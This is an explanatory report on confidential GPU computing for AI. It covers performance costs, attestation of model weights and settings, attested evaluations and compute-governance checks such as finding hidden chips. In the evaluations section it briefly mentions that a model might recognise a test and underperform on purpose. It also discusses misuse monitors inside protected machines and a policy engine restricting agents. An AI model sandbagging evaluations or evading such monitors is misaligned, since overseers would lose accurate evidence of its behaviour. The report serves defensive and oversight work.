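Verma and Drean measured larger losses when adapting existing models. On eight B300s, confidential mode cut throughput by 21% when they updated all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and by 30% when they updated only a small set of added weights. The second method requires less calculation but leaves much of the communication between GPUs in place. They ran each test once per mode, so the figures are approximate. A company planning a training run of several months should first run its own code in both modes for a few hours.

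### Memory and energy

Confidential mode reserves 700 MB, about 0.4% of the 183 GB usable on a B200, which matters only if the model barely fits in memory.

The server's main memory can be a bigger problem. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, a host running older versions of the virtual-machine software QEMU needs twice as much memory as it can allocate to virtual machines, so an operator who misses this warning could buy a server with only half the memory needed. A newer version of QEMU removes the requirement.

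According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode does not increase the GPU's power draw and sometimes lowers it. Energy use per token can still rise, however. In the unpatched single-GPU test, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so each token took about 29% more energy. In the test where throughput fell by only about 2%, energy use per token was almost unchanged.

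### Loading the weights

A server has to copy the model's weights into the GPU each time it starts, and this copy is much slower in confidential mode. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 GB. Asad and Grunseid report one copy rate without encryption and two with it.

| Mode | Rate | Time to copy 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
| Confidential, test of transfer sizes | About 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
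| Confidential, test alongside the GPU links | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

The paper does not explain the difference between the two encrypted rates. The most likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of main memory. Programmers normally speed up copies by "pinning" memory, which fixes it in place so the GPU can read it directly. In ordinary mode, Verma and Drean copied pinned memory at 55.7 GB/s and unpinned memory at 19.2 GB/s. In confidential mode, pinned memory was slower, at 4–11 GB/s compared with 15.0 GB/s for unpinned memory.

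A rate of 51.6 GB/s without encryption therefore suggests that the test used pinned memory, and the 3.5 GB/s measured alongside it is near the bottom of their pinned range. The 10 GB/s test may have used ordinary memory or a faster way of copying pinned memory. Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB/s with one test program and about 11.5 GB/s with another on the same type of GPU, so the choice of test program can make a difference of this size.

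The encryption software could also contribute. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it uses faster processor instructions. But Yin and Wang lost only 3.4% when they disabled the widest encryption instructions, so an old version probably does not explain a threefold difference.

Either rate is acceptable for a server that starts once a month. At 3.5 GB/s, though, loading takes more than twice as long as the 18-second boot Bodea and colleagues measured for a confidential virtual machine. That delay matters to a company that restarts its servers often to renew short-lived keys.

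The loading program can affect loading time more than either rate does. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, in 287 seconds with the default program and in 8.4 seconds with one they had adapted, which copies through several separate GPU sessions at once. Adding more threads within one session does not help. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, 16 threads were about half as fast as one.

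Operators should also keep a model's key-value cache, which holds its intermediate results for a conversation, on the GPU. Some servers move this cache to main memory when the user pauses and copy it back later. In one test by Yin and Wang, this raised the delay before the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode.

### The cost per token

An operator's cost per token depends on the rental price and the throughput:

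relative cost = (confidential price ÷ ordinary price) ÷ (1 − throughput loss)

If a confidential machine and an ordinary one cost the same to rent, a 3% loss of throughput raises the cost per token by 3%, a 15% loss raises it by 18%, and a 39% loss raises it by 64%. If the confidential machine costs 10% more to rent, a 15% loss raises the cost per token by 29%. Azure sells its confidential and ordinary H100 machines as separate types, so a customer can compare their prices in the region it plans to use.

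Small models may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared an H100 with an Intel processor running a 7-billion-parameter model in a confidential virtual machine. For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. The two cost about the same at 128 requests at a time, and longer prompts also made the GPU more competitive. These results depend on 2025 prices, including discounted rates for the processors, so it is worth getting quotes for both.

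### Profilers, timers and health metrics

Confidential mode also makes the GPU harder to observe, even for the company whose model is running on it. Engineers normally find slow code with a profiler, which records each program the GPU runs and how long it takes. NVIDIA's profiler still starts in confidential mode, but Asad and Grunseid found that it turns off tracing of GPU programs. The restriction is deliberate, because a detailed record could leak information about the protected data.

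Confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers for a similar reason. Someone who can time each operation precisely may be able to infer something about the data. NVIDIA says the standard timing function is inaccurate in this mode and advises against using it. The pair found that it can return negative times.

Some serving software times several versions of a calculation at start-up and keeps the fastest. If the timers are unreliable, it may keep a slow version, which can slow the server down. NVIDIA has changed one such program to read a different clock on the GPU.

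Several useful measurements are still available inside the virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid could read the GPU's power draw, memory use and utilization (the share of time it is busy). They could also profile the software running on the CPU and trace its requests to the GPU driver. The serving program can still report its own throughput, delays and errors.

In confidential mode, the server's owner sees much less. The host cannot read GPU memory, and the few control registers it can still read have no public documentation. NVIDIA also tells owners not to install its driver on the host, because the host would then take control of the GPU and the virtual machine could not use it. The owner can still see whether the virtual machine is running, how much network traffic it sends and how much electricity the server uses. To find out whether a GPU is overloaded, the owner needs software inside the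 virtual machine to report it.

The two companies should agree on those reports before deployment. Utilization and error counts reveal little about individual prompts, but frequent readings could show when a customer is busy. A reading every minute is probably enough for maintenance and reveals less than one every second.

### Diagnosing a fault

Throughput, utilization and power together can often narrow down a slowdown without a profiler. Asad and Grunseid describe three patterns in their measurements.

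| Throughput is low and... | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| utilization and power are low | The GPU is waiting for copies | Patch the serving software or change its scheduling |
| utilization is higher than in ordinary mode | The GPUs are busy with encrypted traffic | Spread the model over fewer GPUs |
| utilization reads 100% and power is high | An earlier program left the GPU in a bad state | Reboot the machine |

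If these patterns do not reveal the cause, the engineer can try to reproduce the fault using invented prompts on the same type of server with confidential mode off, where the profiler works normally. A fault that appears in both modes is an ordinary bug, and one that appears only in confidential mode probably involves commands, copies or encrypted links. The test machine must not have access to the real weights, because turning off confidential mode removes their protection.

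The pair also used a GPU debug mode to time individual commands. This mode slowed the GPU, so they excluded those runs from their throughput figures. A relying party should not release production keys to a machine in debug mode.

An engineer who restarts the driver to clear an error loses everything in GPU memory, including any evidence of the cause, and has to reload the model. The GPU loses its session keys when the driver shuts down, and according to NVIDIA it will not start a new session until a reset has wiped it. The guide recommends a setting that keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, which prevents this from happening by accident.

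Some operators also disable memory dumps to protect their keys, as Schambach and colleagues do, so a crashed program may leave only its log. These operators need to decide in advance what to log. Logging full prompts would help with debugging but would put users' data back into a file that needs protection.

### Misuse monitoring inside the protected machine

AI companies check prompts and answers for misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack, using programs that have to read the text. In a confidential deployment, the readable text exists only on the user's device and inside the protected machine, so monitoring on the host or the network sees only encrypted data. The company could run the check on the user's device, but a determined user could remove it, so the check needs to run inside the protected machine.

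Confidential mode may have little effect on monitoring by an AI company that rents its servers, because the company controls the software in the virtual machine and can run its usual checks there. The cloud provider can no longer inspect what its customer is doing. The effect is much greater for a service like Meta's Private Processing, where the operator has promised not to read users' messages, so any check has to run without an employee seeing the text it examines.

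The monitor needs computing power inside the same protected boundary. On an ordinary server, an operator could divide one GPU into isolated parts and give a small one to the monitor, but NVIDIA does not support this in confidential mode. It also does not support the service that lets several programs run efficiently on one GPU at the same time. The operator can instead have the monitor take turns with the main model on the same GPU, give it its own confidential GPU, or run it on the CPU. The CPU may be the best choice for a small monitor, given the costs that Chrapek and colleagues found for small models.

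The company also has to decide what the monitor may send out. Blocking a request inside the machine reveals nothing to the operator, but the user can reword the request and try again. Sending out an account number and a category of misuse lets the company suspend the account. Sending out the conversation lets a person check whether the monitor was right, but breaks the promise of privacy for that conversation.

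Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand. Human reviewers would see 1,000 conversations a day, many of them probably harmless. The service could instead act only after several flags on one account, or ask users for permission to review a conversation when they appeal a suspension. It should tell users which policy it follows before they send anything.

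Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many conversations. A person might split a forbidden task among several accounts, and their requests could go to different servers, so no single monitor would have enough information to detect the misuse. The company could send short summaries to another attested machine that checks for patterns, but that machine would hold information about every user and would need at least as much protection as the others.

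Attesting the monitor also slows updates, because relying parties have to approve each new version. Companies may need to change their monitors within hours when users find a way around them. Companies could keep the program fixed and load signed rules from a separate file, as the *PS-UIE* design does for its list of approved programs. Updates would be much faster, but users would have to trust whoever signs the rules, because a bad rule could flag every conversation and send it out.

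## What a passing result proves and what operators still need to know

A server can pass attestation even if the misuse monitor inside the protected machine is switched off. The table lists seven things an operator might want to know about a server, and the GPU's evidence covers only the first two.

| Question | GPU evidence | CPU evidence | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the GPU genuine? | Yes | No | Trust in NVIDIA's root certificate and a recent revocation check |
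| Is its firmware approved? | Yes, in the sense that NVIDIA released it | No | A rule naming the releases the company accepts |
| Which program started? | No | Yes, if the measurements cover it | The program's reference value |
| Which model is loaded? | No | Only if measured software hashes the weights and records the hash | The hash of the current model |
| Are the safety filter and logging on? | No | Only as settings, if measured software records them | A test that the filter blocks and the log fills |
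| Is the program free of flaws? | No | No | Code review and testing |
| Is the model behaving acceptably? | No | No | Evaluations and monitoring |

### Why the GPU's report leaves out the model

NVIDIA's current result format has 31 fields for each GPU. Besides the certificates, versions and measurements described earlier, they record whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. No field covers the weights, the program that serves the model or the instructions the model runs under.

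The GPU measures firmware and settings but not the model's weights, which arrive later as ordinary data through the encrypted connection. Nothing distinguishes the weights from users' prompts or intermediate results, and the serving program can move or overwrite them at any time. Even if the GPU did hash them, NVIDIA could not supply a reference value for a private model it has never seen.

The processor's launch measurement covers the virtual machine's initial contents, which usually don't include the model weights because those are in a separate file. Software inside the virtual machine therefore has to measure the weights.

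### Binding a model to a report

The program that reads the weights and copies them to the GPU is the loader. Binding a model to the processor's report takes four steps:

1. The processor, or software it has already measured, measures the loader.
2. The loader hashes the weights.
3. The loader adds the hash to a runtime register or puts it in the part of the processor's report reserved for data from the virtual machine.
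4. The model's owner publishes the expected hash, and the relying party compares the two.

The other steps depend on step 1, because a modified loader could hash the approved file and then load a different one. The verifier can rely on the reported hash only because it has already checked the code that calculated it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches such a system for a private model behind an open-source server.

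Measuring the loader takes more steps when it runs in a container. In the confidential containers Imamura describes, a policy lists the container images that may run, and the host puts a hash of that policy into a field of the processor's report at launch. Inside the virtual machine, a policy engine checks the policy against that field before starting anything. A verifier then has to make three comparisons: one for the base system with its policy engine, one for the policy and one for the container image.

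Step 2 can go wrong if the loader reads the file once to hash it and again to load it. Many AI libraries leave a large file on disk and read parts of it as needed. On a rented server the host controls the disk, so it could supply the approved file for hashing and a different one for loading. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same risk for training data by measuring each record when the program uses it. For model weights, the loader can avoid the risk by copying them into protected memory, then hashing and using that copy.

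Hashing the model file takes little time if the loader divides the work among processor cores. If one core hashes 2 GB a second, it would take 70 seconds to hash a 140 GB model. Splitting the file into 16 parts, with a core for each, would cut that to between four and five seconds, after which the loader hashes the list of 16 results. Reading the file from disk may well take longer than hashing it.

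The loader does not have to repeat this for every request. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result in every later attestation. This is reasonable as long as nobody can alter the weights in memory afterwards, which confidential mode and the virtual machine's isolation are meant to prevent.

The hash also has to cover everything that makes up the model. Companies often customize a large model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A hash of the large model alone would stay the same if someone swapped the adapter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* covers both with one hash, while Bodea and colleagues measure the model, adapters, agent code and policy separately. Separate hashes seem more useful, because the operator can see which part changed.

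The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, can change the model's answers as much as an adapter can. *Trusted Model Environment* includes the prompt in a signed statement for each answer, along with the model's hash and the user's input. If an answer is disputed, the user could use that statement to show which model gave it and under which instructions.

A company can skip the runtime register by storing the weights on a read-only disk and putting the disk's hash in the measured start-up program. The launch measurement then covers the model as well. But every new model changes the launch measurement, so the company has to update its key-release policy each time.

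Key release can also help show which model version a machine is running. If each version has its own decryption key, a machine that has received only the key for version 8 cannot decrypt version 7. This helps the model's owner, who knows which keys it released. Customers who want to know which model they are using still need the published hash.

### A hash is only as useful as the review behind it

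A program written to record users' prompts can still pass attestation. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued that a program's hash only identifies the program and doesn't guarantee anything about what it does.

What outsiders can do about it depends on what the developer publishes.

| The developer publishes | Can outsiders calculate the hash? | What can they review? |
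|---|---|---|
| Only the hash | No | Nothing |
| The compiled program | Yes | The compiled program, which is slow work |
| The source code, without a reproducible build | No | The source, but they cannot link it to the running program |
| The source code, with a reproducible build | Yes | The source of the program that is running |

Most builds are not reproducible by default. Compilers and packaging tools often write the time, folder names or other details of the machine into the finished file, so two people who compile the same source get different hashes. To fix this, developers have to remove such details and specify the exact version of every tool and library.

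An attestable build, which Imamura credits to Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), avoids much of this work. The developer compiles the program inside a protected machine, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. An ordinary build is enough, and the source can stay private. But the relying party has to trust the chip maker's keys for one more purpose, and also has to trust the compiler, which could add code that is not in the source. Imamura therefore requires the building software to be open to inspection.

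A reviewer can read source code line by line, but nobody can work out how a model will answer by reading its billions of weights. Retraining the model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce an identical file. Outsiders therefore have to judge a model mainly by testing it.

A public log of releases, like the one Meta uses for WhatsApp, keeps a developer from quietly giving one customer a special version, but it does not show that a release is safe either. Imamura discusses a code transparency service, a more general kind of log that would also record signed claims about builds, policies and reviews. A customer could then see who had reviewed the release as well as which release it was.

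### What Apple opens to inspection

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes one of the most open designs among large AI services. The system handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and it originally ran on servers with Apple's own chips.

Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with valid certificates and logged software can read it. The device makes these checks automatically.

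The servers also have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. This makes the privacy promise easier to review, because researchers can focus on the few places where data could get out instead of tracing it through the whole system.

Anyone who has a recent Mac with at least 16 GB of memory can do some of that research. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's tools let people check the log's consistency, download the programs for each release, start a release on their own machine and modify it to see how it works. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* notes that the local version has "minor modifications" so that it can run on a Mac.

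Apple publishes the source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to study most of the system in compiled form. They can use the demonstration models that come with the tools to see how the software handles a prompt, but they can learn little from them about how Apple's production models behave.

Review can also come late. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a user's device can trust a release that no outsider has examined. If Apple deliberately shipped a program that copied prompts, it would leave permanent evidence against itself, which is probably a strong deterrent. That wouldn't prevent an honest mistake, which could affect users for weeks before researchers got the file.

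Users cannot check the hardware themselves. Apple photographs the components in high resolution at the factory, seals the server and inspects it again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines management's claims about its controls over the provisioning system for the year to July 2025. The examination covers Apple's procedures, so it supplements the software checks but does not replace them.

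The extension to Google's data centres follows the same approach. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service and will publish all the programs. It will also give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which should be better than a simulation on a Mac. But a published design shows only what a company intends to run, and early users had less protection than the full design provides because Apple was still phasing it in.

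### Evaluations inside protected hardware

An AI company may not want to give an outside auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may not want to give the company the test questions in case the company trains the model on them. If the company runs the test itself, everyone else has to trust the score it reports.

For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets an auditor test a company's model without either side having to show its files to the other. Both sides check the attestation of a protected machine that starts from a published image, then send it their encrypted files. The machine runs the test in isolation and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, program and questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log.

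The design also covers later use of the model. A second protected machine gets the statement from the log, hashes the model it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Each answer comes with a signed statement of the model, the prompt and the test score, so the user knows the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It sent 500 prompts for each of three tests and repeated the tests on ordinary machines for comparison.

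| | Protected, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 8 CPU cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Score on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary machine with four cores. A test that produces 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours on the protected machine, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

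Most of that cost comes from running the model on a CPU. The protection itself reduced speed by only about 10%, although it doubled the rental price because the team needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a confidential GPU to cost as little as five times the price of using an ordinary GPU. That estimate now looks pessimistic because, at equal rental prices, even the largest throughput loss reported earlier, 62.8%, would multiply the cost by only 2.7.

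A more serious limit is that the tested model may not be the one deployed. To fit the model into the protected machine, the team had to compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The compressed model, shown in the three CPU columns, scored about six to ten points lower on the knowledge test than the full model did on the GPU. The paper attributes the difference to the compression and a different limit on text length. The design lets a company test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that one came from the other. The two can still behave differently, so a relying party should prefer a score for the exact model it will use.

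The three CPU scores also differ by up to four points, although the model and the test were the same. According to the paper, this comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers. A company could therefore run an attested test several times and show only the best result, which would still have a valid signature.

Imamura warns about the same problem with attested code reviews, since a developer can run many and disclose only the favourable ones. He advises relying parties to specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever the developer discloses. They could also fix the number of runs and require a log entry at the start of each one, so that a missing result would be visible.

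Attestation also cannot improve a poor test. An accurate, signed score is still misleading if the questions don't cover the behaviour that matters, or if the model recognizes the test and does worse on purpose, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a possibility.

*PAL\*M* extends the idea to training and runs on hardware much closer to a real deployment, an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. A developer can use it to show that a model came from a particular dataset, or that a compressed model came from a particular original, without revealing the models or the dataset.

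Training data is harder to measure than a model because it may not fit in memory and training programs read it in random order. An ordinary hash of the records would change with the order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a type of hash that does not. This is similar to adding up a number for each record, which gives the same total in any order.

They report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their stated goal was low overhead compared with the same confidential machine, so this figure probably excludes the overhead of confidential mode itself. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated tool for finding attacks on protocols. Their threat model excludes physical attacks, which matters here because a developer who wants a false certificate may own the machine that produces it.

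Imamura would run such services on hardware belonging to a neutral party for that reason. His own proposal applies the approach to private source code. One protected machine links the source to the finished program, as in an attestable build, and another links the same source to the results of automated checks. The verifier then makes two comparisons:

measurement of the running program = measurement in the build certificate

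source hash in the build certificate = source hash in the audit certificate

If both match, the running program came from the source code that went through the checks. A company can use the same pair of certificates for any number of servers. If the manufacturer later withdraws trust from the firmware that produced a certificate, the company has to rerun the build or the checks.

Imamura has built only a small part of this. His prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax and runs a standard tool that looks for common security mistakes. The result is useful, but finding no mistakes with this tool is much weaker evidence than a proof that the program is safe, and a large server program would need many more checks.

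### An outdated model with logging switched off

Here is an example with invented hashes. A company approves a virtual machine image with the measurement 4be1. The image contains the serving program, which reads its settings and the model's weights from disk after it starts. The approved settings, with the hash a210, turn on the misuse filter and logging. The approved model is version 8, with the hash e93b.

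A disk fails, and an engineer restores the server from an old backup. The server now has version 7 of the model (hash 06d8) and settings from a test period when logging was off (hash 5f7c).

The server passes every hardware check. The GPU is genuine, its firmware is approved, the processor's protection is on and the image's measurement is still 4be1. Both versions of the model use the same decryption key, so key release doesn't reveal the mistake either. Users get sensible answers from last year's model, and the company's misuse team receives no records from that server.

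To reveal both faults, the serving program has to hash the two files as it loads them and add the results to a runtime register that starts at zero:

register = H(H(0, settings hash), weights hash)

The verifier calculates the expected value from a210 and e93b and finds that the register does not match. The register alone does not show which files are wrong, so the verifier also needs the machine's list of entries, which contains 5f7c and 06d8. With that list, the company can identify both files at once.

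The relying party could still accept version 7 by mistake. Version 7 was once an approved model, so its hash is probably still on the company's public list, and a rule that accepts any published hash would accept it. The company has to mark old versions as withdrawn, just as it has to remove old drivers from its key-release policy.

Other faults would remain whatever the company measured.

| Fault | Hardware checks | What would reveal it |
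|---|---|---|
| Version 7 is loaded | Pass | The hash of the weights |
| The settings turn logging off | Pass | The hash of the settings |
| Logging is on, but the host blocks the records | Pass | No measurement; numbered records would show a gap |
| A bug stops the program from logging long prompts | Pass | No measurement; a test or a code review could |
| The filter is on but misses a new kind of misuse | Pass | No measurement; testing and monitoring could |
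| Version 8 gives dangerous answers | Pass | No measurement; an evaluation could |

The last four servers would have the hashes the company expects. To detect blocked records, the company could add a rising counter to each log entry, as Bodea and colleagues do to prevent anyone from substituting an old copy of a log. If entries 41 and 44 arrived without 42 and 43, the company would know that two entries were missing.

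The company can catch some of the other faults with a simple test: send a prompt that the filter should block, then confirm that the filter blocks it and that a record arrives. If attestation shows that 5,000 servers have the same measurements for the program, settings and model, a careful test on one of them is good evidence about all of them. Without attestation, the company would be guessing that the other 4,999 run the same software.

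### Restricting what a model can do

A company can also measure a program that restricts the model, which is easier to review than the model itself. Bodea and colleagues write that confidential hardware cannot directly control how an AI agent behaves, so they put a policy engine between the agent and everything outside it. The engine checks each request to use a tool or contact another agent and blocks any the policy does not allow.

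In one example, a financial agent may fetch data from one market-data tool and pass it to one other agent. The policy engine blocks any request from the model to send the data elsewhere. An operator who has reviewed the engine and policy, and sees their hashes in the attestation report, has good reason to believe that the restriction applies whatever the model writes.

That design is probably the closest attestation comes to supporting a claim about behaviour. It works for rules that a simple program can enforce, such as which tools an agent may use, but it can't establish whether the agent's advice is sound. An agent can also do damage with the tools it is allowed to use. The design also assumes that a measured component keeps behaving as it should.

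### The case for a narrow proof

People who build these systems could fairly reply that attestation was never meant to do most of this. Allen and colleagues define a trusted computer as one meant to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. Such a computer, they note, can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the forecast is right. Buyers who expect more usually do so because of marketing.

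Their better argument is that the customer no longer has to trust the cloud service's administrators. Apple points out that administrators of an ordinary cloud service can use powerful access to fix an outage, and that it is very hard to limit what they do with it. An administrator backing up a failing server might accidentally copy users' data. Criminals also try to steal administrators' passwords to get that access. Those passwords are much less useful when the host cannot read the protected machine's memory.

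This is a substantial benefit even if the model is mediocre and the program has bugs. A large cloud provider may have hundreds of people who can access a given host, and the customer knows none of them. Most customers seem better off trusting two chip manufacturers and one known program instead.

The benefit of attestation depends on how the system is deployed. In Schambach and colleagues' example, a Kubernetes administrator who can open a shell inside the virtual machine must still be trusted, even though the hardware works perfectly. On the Nitro Enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used, Amazon supplies both the server and the protection, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains little. Technicians with physical access to the machine must also be trusted, because the chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they protect against.

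Operators also still have to trust the people who write and approve the software. Requiring a second person to approve each release, and logging the release where outsiders can examine it, makes it much harder for one of those people to make a harmful change unnoticed.

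## Using attestation to check compliance with rules on AI compute

A regulator can use the same signed reports as a model owner who rents a server, but it can't assume that the company it is inspecting wants the check to work. In the deployments described so far, the company renting the server wanted an accurate result, and a server that failed the check didn't receive the key to the model. A company under inspection already has its own model, so a server that fails the check keeps running, and the regulator has to decide what to do next.

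The company also keeps the chips in its own building for years, where its own technicians have access to them. Manufacturers don't guarantee security against physical attack, so this is the hardest setting for attestation. And the company chooses which machines to connect to the check.

Proposals for regulating AI compute ask attestation to help answer four questions.

| Question | What a GPU server's evidence shows today | What is missing |
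|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | The identity of each chip that answers | Any sign of chips that do not answer |
| Where are they? | Nothing | A timed exchange with servers in known places |
| What kind of work are they doing? | Which program started, if the machine measured it | A record of what the program did afterwards |
| How much computation have they done? | Nothing | A counter that the owner cannot reset or bypass |

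### Twenty mechanisms and four ratings

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to determine which of these proposals engineers could build. It rates 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor what chips do, six verify what their owners claim and seven enforce rules. Some get two ratings because a simple version is much closer to use than an ambitious one.

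| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial products |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, attesting a workload to a regulator, hardware off-switches |
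| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Attestation appears in two rows because existing products were designed for cloud customers. A regulator needs more detail about the workload than those customers do, and evidence that holds up against an owner who may have a government's resources.

The reasons for the other ratings are similar. Software can already recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model in one set of experiments that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against a cluster owner who disguises the training.

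Counting operations is even harder. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

One alternative spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100, though Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room to protect them from tampering. Another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. Its effect on speed is unknown. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

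The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without an expert panel or any tests, so a one-step difference between them is not very reliable. The overall pattern is more convincing: a national regulator can do a good deal with billing records and customer identity checks, while a treaty between rivals would depend mostly on mechanisms that do not exist yet.

Ansari argues that treaty hardware does not have to be impossible to attack if attacks leave evidence that inspectors could find, as in nuclear verification. That is a sensible standard, but today's servers may not meet it. KU Leuven said its researchers' attack on server memory, described earlier, could leave no trace.

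### Training across many servers

Ansari gives workload attestation a low rating partly because, citing an earlier report, the paper holds that confidential computing does not support several GPUs together. That is out of date for single servers, where NVIDIA now supports up to eight GPUs in one protected machine.

The paper's wider point still holds, because large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. A run on 10,000 GPUs would involve 1,250 eight-GPU servers, or about 139 of NVIDIA's newest 72-GPU racks, each producing its own evidence. That evidence wouldn't show whether the servers worked on the same run, or whether another hundred servers joined over the network. NVIDIA's engineers still list binding separate devices together as an unsolved problem.

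A measured training program could record the identity of every server it exchanges data with, and the regulator could compare the records. Each server would also need a trustworthy count of its operations, which current attestation reports do not contain. Ansari finds no system ready to prove what happened in a training run of this size at an acceptable cost. Confidential mode also slows traffic between servers, so a developer would have a commercial reason to resist using it.

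An owner can also divide a training run. The open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, its developers could in theory have hidden the training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the machines synchronized only every 38 minutes. A regulator watching for heavy traffic between servers might therefore see nothing unusual.

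### 10,000 accelerators pass and 500 are missing

Attestation gives a regulator information only about chips that somebody connects to the attestation system. If a company declares 10,000 accelerators that all pass attestation and keeps another 500 undeclared in a rented warehouse, the regulator sees 10,000 passes, just as it would if the warehouse were empty.

Whether 500 hidden chips matter depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the declared chips would reach that total in 29 days and the hidden ones in about 19 months. But adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari. The hidden chips could do 10²³ operations in under six days, which is enough to retrain a model to drop its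 safety behaviour without using any declared machine.

To find them, the regulator has to compare the attestation results with records that the company does not control.

Sales records are the best place to start. If the manufacturer's records show 10,500 chips delivered and 10,000 have attested, the regulator can ask the company about the other 500 by serial number. Some will be broken, in storage or sold. Attestation gives each chip its own identity, so the company cannot count one chip twice. But sales records do not cover chips bought second-hand through another country, or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

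For now, few manufacturers could be outside an attestation scheme, because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Ansari expects this concentration to last until between 2032 and 2036, which is roughly when on-chip counters might be in wide use if work on them started now.

Power records are of limited help in finding hidden chips. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, the declared chips use 15 megawatts and the hidden ones 0.75. Hidden chips in the same building would raise its power use by 5%, but so could a busy month. In a separate warehouse, they would show up only in the electricity supplier's records or on an infrared image. Power use also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring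 raises false alarms.

Inspectors can find undeclared chips quickly if the chips are in the declared building. If the 500 are mixed in with the 10,000, an inspector who picks 60 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − (10,000 ÷ 10,500)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspector can use attestation to read each chip's identity and look it up on the list. But sampling chips in the declared building won't reveal any in the warehouse. To find those, the regulator needs tips, customs data or the right to inspect undeclared sites. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward tips about smuggled chips with 10–30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

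*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report of NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The GPUs were presumably genuine, so they would have passed attestation in either country.

### Timing a chip's reply

A device certificate identifies a chip, not a place. To check the place, a trusted server in a known location, called a landmark, can send the chip a nonce and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

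distance ≤ speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an operator says a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, and the server receives the GPU's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a challenge. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the GPU is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km from the server. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because the round trip over fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, since a radio link can be faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 600 km, which still excludes Shanghai.

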